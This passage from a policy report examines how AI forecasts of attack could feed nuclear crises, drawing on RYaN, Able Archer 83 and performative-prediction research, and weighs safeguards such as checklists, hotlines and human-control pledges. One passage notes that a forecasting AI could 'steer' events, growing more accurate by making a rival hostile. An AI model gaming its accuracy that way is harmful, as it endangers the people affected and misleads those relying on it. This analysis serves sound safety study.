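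Miles also points out that the story of panic in Moscow comes largely from Gordievsky, and that nobody has found the urgent telegrams Gordievsky remembered. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script reached nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. But the board's account has the alert ending by 11 November, and historians have also disagreed about when the exercise began. A letter reproduced in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrects an article that said the exercise started on 2 November.

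The two sides rely partly on evidence about different people. The signs of alarm come mostly from air force units and intelligence officers, and the signs of calm mostly from the Politburo and senior commanders. A local commander could have prepared for an attack that the Politburo thought very unlikely. Accounts of the computer also conflict. The board's sources described a working model, but in 1986 Warsaw Pact officials still thought RYaN's technology needed significant improvement. The two accounts may describe different programs, one that measured the balance of power and another that sorted warning signs.

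The case that RYaN nearly caused a war in November 1983 is therefore weak. The best-documented examples of the reporting cycle date from the following spring, and no RYaN report from the month of the exercise has come to light. The evidence that Moscow's demands distorted the reports it received is much stronger.

### Predictions that change what happens

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the event it predicts more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. A warning of attack can be either, because the alert that follows may frighten a rival into striking or persuade it to call off a planned attack. Many forecasts are meant to be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who estimate a patient's risk of a disease in order to prevent it.

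Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Engineers train a model on past data and put it to use. People then act on its predictions, which changes the data, so the engineers retrain it and the cycle starts again. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) stands for the data that arise when people use a model with those settings. The settings θ* are "performatively stable" if:

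θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ*)

Here ℓ measures the model's error on a case z, and E is the average over all cases. The equation means that no other settings would better fit the data produced by using the model, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining leads to such a point if, roughly, the world changes only a little when the model does.

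A model that has stabilised under repeated retraining can still be a bad one. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining settles on the settings with the largest error, once the effect of the predictions on the data is counted. Good accuracy is not always reassuring either, because a model can shape events and still make predictions that no practical test can tell apart from the true outcomes (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model improves by finding patterns in the world, from steering, in which it improves because its predictions have moved the world towards them. Through steering, an AI system that forecasts hostility could get more accurate by making the rival hostile.

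Sometimes no forecast can be right. In the earlier example, an alert cut the chance of an attack from 40 per cent to 10. If the government raises its alert whenever the forecast is 20 per cent or more, a forecast at or above that level lowers the true chance to 10 per cent, while a forecast below it leaves the chance at 40. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, one with the alert and one without, and leaving the decision to the government.

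### Illustration: two governments that frighten each other

In an example with invented figures, two rival governments each estimate the chance that the other will attack. Each starts at 10 per cent, the figure its own evidence supports. After that, each new estimate is 10 percentage points plus g times the other side's last estimate, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Here g measures how much of one side's fear passes to the other.

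| Value of g | After one exchange | After three | After nine | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The final figure x has to satisfy x = 10 + gx, which gives:

x = 10 / (1 − g)

After one exchange the three cases look almost the same, so leaders would have trouble telling early on which one they were in. Small differences in g also matter more as g rises. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 points to the final estimate, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50.

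Each government can see only what the other does about its estimate, not the estimate itself. So g depends on how much each government does when its estimate rises, how much of that its rival notices, and how threatening the rival finds what it notices. A government with exposed weapons is likely to do more. According to Miles, the US National Security Council tried to make the 1983 Able Archer exercise look less threatening by keeping President Reagan and other senior figures out of it, to signal that it was only a rehearsal. If g is the product of the three factors, halving any one of them cuts g from 0.8 to 0.4, and the estimates settle at about 17 per cent instead of 50.

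One calm government can hold down both sides' estimates. If g is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, the estimates settle at about 21 and 14 per cent respectively. Perroots kept the American value of g low by advising against a matching alert.

If the real danger rises with the fear, the estimates can also look accurate. Suppose both systems settle on a 50 per cent chance of attack, and attacks follow in half of such crises. An auditor would find both systems perfectly calibrated, even though the same evidence would have led to attacks in only a fifth of crises if g had been 0.5.

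### Illustration: a rival that mobilises after our alert

In another invented case, a system estimates a 20 per cent chance that a rival is planning an attack. The leader raises the alert, and the next day the rival mobilises. The system then has to estimate how strongly the mobilisation points to an attack.

A system that ignores the leader's alert might assume that a rival planning an attack has a 95 per cent chance of mobilising, and that a peaceful one has only a 10 per cent chance. Its new estimate is:

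(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

But a peaceful rival that has just seen its enemy go on alert is very likely to mobilise too. If that chance is 85 per cent, the estimate hardly moves:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 22%

The first system treats the mobilisation as independent evidence of the rival's plans, when most of it is a reaction to the alert. The error grows if the leader raises the alert again and the rival responds again. The first system's estimate then rises from 70 to 96 per cent, while the second's rises from 22 to 24. In James Johnson's fictional crisis over Taiwan, the American system makes the same error as the first system when its estimate rises from 82 to 95 per cent after China responds to an American alert.

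The 22 per cent figure is the estimated probability that the rival was already planning an attack. The alert may have created a new danger by persuading a peaceful rival that it must strike first. A good system would estimate that danger separately, because the leader can reduce it by standing some forces down. But if the rival had been planning to attack all along, standing down could make things worse.

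Governments do not always have the record of their own moves that a system would need to avoid this error. During the board's review of the war scare, many American officials told it that they could not match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. Commanders had wide freedom in how they ran exercises, and some ran them more aggressively than others. An AI system could match the two sets of events in seconds if the armed forces gave it access to both. Secrecy may prevent that, since the most provocative operations are often known to the fewest people.

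### Could forecasts prompt restraint instead?

A forecast that shows the danger of a spiral could help to stop one. When g is 0.8 in the first illustration, only 10 points of each government's 50 per cent estimate come from its own evidence, and the other 40 come from the rival's fear. If both leaders could see this, they would have a strong reason to stand down together.

Something like this may have happened after Able Archer. On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. By the following spring, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises, according to the National Security Archive. But the evidence about Reagan is mixed. His national security adviser later recalled that the president thought the Soviet leaders were either strangely paranoid or pretending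 to be afraid, and that the United States could ignore them either way.

Better estimates might have encouraged more restraint. In May and August 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this judgement far too confident, given how little the agencies knew about Kremlin decisions, and thought it had kept the United States from reconsidering actions that might look like preparations for war. Schaefer and colleagues think RYaN may have increased the fears that later led Moscow towards disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev. If so, the programme could have raised the risk of war and also helped to end the arms race a few years later.

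Sharing forecasts would be harder than making them, because governments can have reasons to mislead each other. A government planning an attack would gladly share a reassuring estimate, and one seeking concessions might exaggerate its readiness to fight.

This incentive to mislead is also part of a well-known argument about why wars are hard to predict. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that war arises from what rivals cannot know about each other. Fighting harms both sides, so two states that agreed on how a war would end could usually find a settlement that both preferred.

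Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would do each of them damage equal to 10. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 50 from a war and State B can expect 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if B mistakenly thinks A has only a 30 per cent chance, B expects 60 from a war and will offer A no more than 40. A will not accept less than 50, so they may fight.

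An outside forecaster can see much of what both states know, but the states have already taken that into account in their bargaining. The remaining uncertainty is whether one state has misjudged the other's strength, and if the forecaster could easily see that mistake, the state making it probably could too. On this argument, AI may get much better at identifying which disputes could lead to war without getting nearly as good at predicting which ones will. If it did discover what the other state was hiding and told both sides, they might reach a deal, which would make its forecast of war wrong.

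Gartzke's argument sets no fixed limit on forecasting. The day before war with Iran began, some language models correctly described it as near, because the American build-up was by then visible. Some wars also have other causes. Two governments with perfect information about each other's forces might still fight if each knew that whoever struck first would win. An accurate forecast that the other side was about to attack would then be a reason to attack sooner.

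### What makes the feedback grow or fade

A warning system cannot sustain a crisis if its readers have stopped being afraid. The Soviet war scare faded even though the KGB's warning system, RYaN, kept running. By late 1984 the expected attack had not come, and the search for signs of it had apparently produced nothing solid. Two of the leaders most suspicious of American intentions were also gone, as the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, had lost his post and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had died. KGB officers began to treat requests for RYaN reports as a ritual. Yet the KGB was still compiling monthly summaries in April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

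Human weakness also slowed the cycle. The London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and its officers discussed their doubts. An AI system would not miss a report, and it could update its estimate within minutes of every blood drive or newspaper story. If the rival had a similar system, a cycle that took months in 1984 could take hours, leaving less time for the absence of an attack to calm anyone.

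The feedback is more likely to grow if a rising estimate automatically triggers a visible alert, or if a system counts alarming moves but cannot record calming ones. It is more likely to fade if leaders choose precautions that the rival will not mistake for an attack, explain them over a hotline, and have forces that can survive while they wait. A delay helps only if leaders use it to get evidence that their own actions did not produce, such as an intercepted order that the rival wrote before their alert.

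Nobody appears to have documented a crisis in which AI forecasts on two sides reinforced each other. Proving that this had happened would require timed records of both governments' estimates and orders. Historians still do not have the Soviet records of this kind for November 1983.

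## Whether organisations can use a forecast without letting it decide

A forecast can contribute to a crisis only if people act on it. In most governments, several people handle a forecast before the leader hears it, and any of them can catch a mistake or introduce one.

### From the model to the leader

Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance that a rival will attack within a week at 30 per cent. Its repeated runs ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The output includes a note that the satellite images are two days old and that the figure assumes the rival is not holding its annual exercise. On the way to the leader, the estimate could change like this:

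| Who passes it on | Message | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | "30 per cent, based on troop movements" | The range and the assumption about the exercise disappear, because the form has one box for a probability |
| Agency head | "A serious risk, at least 30 per cent" | A missile specialist's objection goes into an annex |
| Adviser | "The AI and our analysts agree that an attack is likely, and the military wants to disperse the bombers" | One estimate now looks like two, and a proposal for action comes with it |

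By the end, 30 per cent has become "likely", although nobody has lied or received new evidence.

The agency head also has a personal reason to pass on a high figure. He could once have lowered an analyst's figure in conversation without leaving a trace, but software logs its forecasts. Suppose he thinks the chance of an attack is 10 per cent. If he says so and the attack comes, investigators will find that he lowered the machine's figure, and he rates the damage to his career at 100. If he repeats the machine's figure and nothing happens, he looks a little alarmist, which he rates at 5. His expected loss is 10 if he reports what he believes (0.10 × 100) and 4.5 if he repeats the machine's figure (0.90 × 5). On these numbers, he protects himself by repeating it whenever he thinks an attack is more than about 5 per cent likely.

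Political pressure can instead make the estimate sound lower. An adviser who knows that the leader has staked her reputation on next week's summit may describe 30 per cent as "unlikely", which is also accurate.

A government could require every copy of the figure to carry its range, its main assumption and the name of the system that produced it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He warns that leaders may have no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped what they are reading, so the disclosure would already have to be on the page. Analysts would also have to label their own work at each earlier stage. Otherwise, the label on the final report would leave out a summary that a junior analyst had made with a chatbot two steps before.

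### The warnings of 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain spent months warning their allies, and then the public, that an invasion was coming. Many European officials and the Ukrainian government doubted the warnings. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave the country by road.

People who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine had reasons. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. It was right about the cost, but Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. Many Europeans also remembered 2003, when the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that talk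 of war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

A more accurate percentage would not have removed any of these reasons. Nobody can confirm a forecast until the event happens, so people judge it by who sent it, how well it fits what they already think and what they would lose by believing it. A good record helps, but only on similar questions. For example, many American officials who correctly predicted the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

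Although Ukraine's government doubted that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion, Ukrainian commanders moved many aircraft and air defence units shortly before the first missiles landed, which helped these forces survive. A government can take precautions with few drawbacks even against an event that it thinks unlikely. A nuclear power has fewer such precautions available, because dispersing its bombers may frighten its rival.

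### When agreement means little

The Iraq case also shows that several reports can rest on one source. Before the war, American agencies said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Most of their evidence came from a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up.

AI could produce the same false agreement without anyone lying. Agencies may buy forecasts from the same company, or run different models on the same satellite images and news reports. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A second warning loses most of its value when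 the models share errors.

A separate assessment would need some evidence that the main assessment did not use, and its analysts would need to write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. Each team should list its sources so that a reader can spot the overlap. Anyone who disagrees should record a figure, a reason and the observation that would change their mind. The leader should see this on the same page as the main estimate. This process would take at least a few hours, unless a second team was already following the crisis.

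Recording dissent does not guarantee that it will change a decision or prevent a surprise. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the United States invaded five months later. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing views after its officers dismissed warnings of war in 1973, but Hamas's attack in 2023 still surprised the country.

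### Pauses, training and second opinions

Surgical teams commonly pause before the first incision to confirm aloud the patient's identity and the operation. When Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist of this kind in eight hospitals for the World Health Organization, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. But David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation. A crisis checklist could include questions about what the leader's own forces have done in the past two days, what the rival would be doing if it were afraid, and who in the room disagrees, but answering them could easily become a formality too.

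Some direct evidence supports making people think before they see a machine's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw it with an explanation. But participants disliked the most effective versions the most, so a leader in a hurry might have such a feature switched off.

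Aviation offers a model for checklists, but it also shows that human intervention can be dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Lauren Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches an F/A-18. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy can rely on the computer because it has observed a great many launches. No government has observed a series of nuclear attacks, so it cannot know in the same way when its officers should not override a forecast.

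Kahn thinks armed forces may handle these problems better than companies, because they control how their people train. Training could include system failures, which reduced deference in Tao's experiment. A good exercise would mix false alarms, missed attacks and correct warnings, and score each officer on telling them apart. Officers should also do some exercises without the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves.

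Governments can also keep each forecasting model's outputs out of the others' inputs, so that one model's mistakes don't influence the rest. Giving the models different evidence as well would do more to prevent shared mistakes, but it would make each model less accurate on its own.

### Explanations, rival explanations and a telephone call

A leader who sees "60 per cent chance of attack" at the top of a page may read everything below it as support for that figure. Her staff could instead put the rival explanations first and the probability last. The closest evidence is about analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every explanation and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this technique or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make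 judgements less consistent. The analysts did not follow all the steps and were not looking at a machine's forecast, so the result is only a reason to test this order before relying on it.

Asking the system for an explanation has limits too. Messmer distinguishes programs that follow fixed rules, which give the same answer every time for reasons an engineer can trace, from neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain and sometimes impossible to repeat. Language models are neural networks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep records of the reasoning its AI systems write out. These records would help investigators afterwards, but a model's stated reasons can mislead, as GPT-3.5's did in Tao's experiment.

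Rerunning the forecast with each main source removed in turn avoids that problem. Suppose the estimate is 60 per cent with one intercepted message and 15 per cent without it. The leader then knows her decision depends on that message and can ask who intercepted it and whether the rival could have planted it.

She can also ask the rival. During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line in 1963. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow, before Soviet officers could draw their own conclusions, that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate.

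A rival that plans to attack will lie, so the best question for a leader to ask is one whose answer she can check. If she asks when the missile brigade will return to base and the rival says noon tomorrow, she can check by satellite then. The rival may also not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports a September 2026 agreement, but it is unclear whether officials could use that channel to ask about troop movements.

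### A simulated crisis, played three times

The European Leadership Network, a London-based network of policy experts, tested one safeguard, automatic warnings about possible bias, in a simulated nuclear crisis. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop with military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals. Each group went through the same crisis three times. In the first round, the players had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion. In the second, the organisers added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruptions. In the third, they kept these and added the warnings, which appeared at points where bias might enter the decision and did not recommend any action.

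Participants trusted the AI selectively. They treated its output as confirmation when it matched their group's view, and when it did not, they were more likely to set it aside than to examine it. Few groups described moments when someone would ask what the model assumed or how they would detect an error in it. A forecast used this way can only make people surer of what they already think.

Groups tended to defer to people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. Participants said it became socially harder to object once a group had provisionally agreed. They thought that graphs and sliders made the AI's output look more credible, and that the timing of its warnings could set the pace of a discussion. One participant pointed out that a reassuring forecast can also be dangerous, because a leader who sees a low probability of conflict may take risks she would otherwise avoid.

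The workshop cannot show whether the bias warnings helped. Pogrebna and Paul do not give the number of participants or compare decisions across the rounds. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third round. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias. Many of the findings are participants' opinions about what real leaders would do.

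*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes a stricter method. Researchers would simplify a wargame, vary one feature, such as whether the players have an AI adviser, and repeat it dozens or hundreds of times. They need that many repetitions to detect an effect reliably. For example, if half of all teams wrongly raise the alert without bias warnings and 30 per cent do so with them, researchers would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With five officials in a team, that is 900 people. Rautenbach adds that military decision-support systems are classified, so outside researchers have to guess what they look like.

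### What a promise of human control covers

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a human will decide. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

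The sentence is narrower than Messmer's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. An AI system could estimate the chance of an attack, write the scenarios and rank the options, and a president who then gave the order would still have formal control of the decision.

Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who only approves a machine's decision is involved in it. Voice of America reported that no written statement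 released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The prospects for a wider agreement look poor, judging by the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

All the nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording varies. Russia promised that human judgement will play "a decisive role", and China promised that humans will take "ultimate responsibility". As of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions, and the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

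The American wording comes closest to covering forecasts. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and a forecast of attack would inform those decisions. But the Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" concerns weapons, and requires a person to select and authorise the target. It doesn't cover what a person must do with a forecast, so an analyst who reads a machine's summary and forwards it unchanged might count as a human in the loop.

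American law is narrower. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. That principle applies after the president has decided. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the draft would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, a ban that a separate bill had proposed. Neither the law nor the draft sets a standard for the estimates that a president reads before deciding. The draft would, however, create a register of system failures and near misses, which could include bad forecasts.

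The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain, it does not cover decision-support systems, which "structure the decision space before the human enters it". ExecutiveGov reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, in a memorandum that also replaced Biden's policy on AI in national security.

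Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the new version to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. A warning of attack does neither, so even this rule might not cover it. Extending the rule to warnings could backfire, because the agency head who feared blame for lowering a machine's figure would fear it more if he were the only person accountable.

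Suppose one leader receives a page that gives a 60 per cent chance of attack and lists three levels of alert to choose from. Another receives three possible explanations of the same evidence, a specialist's objection and a question to ask over the hotline. A human decides in both cases, as both governments promised, but the first leader is much more likely to raise the alert because her page lists no other options.

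### Who has tested the safeguards

The times in this table are rough estimates for a government that has prepared in advance.

| Safeguard | Time it takes in a crisis | Who took part in the closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or forced pause | 5 to 15 minutes | Surgical teams, and volunteers choosing ingredients |
| Training with system failures | None, but days of practice beforehand | Tao's 113 players, most without relevant expertise |
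| Separately built models | A few minutes | Language models answering test questions, with no decision-makers |
| Rival explanations before the probability | 10 minutes to read, an hour or more to write | 50 intelligence analysts, without AI |
| Explanations of the output | Minutes to rerun a forecast, up to an hour to question it | Israeli military personnel approving simulated strikes |
| Automatic bias warnings | A few minutes | The European Leadership Network's workshop groups |
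| Hotline | Minutes to hours, if the rival answers | National leaders in real crises, without AI |

None of these tests gave an AI forecast of nuclear attack to a head of government or the advisers who would brief one. The best evidence on reducing deference comes from volunteers, and the hotline is the only safeguard that leaders have actually used.

A leader who has until the evening could use all of these measures, but one who has ten minutes could use only what her staff had already prepared: officers who had seen the system fail, models already running separately, and a page that listed the rival explanations and any dissent before the forecast.
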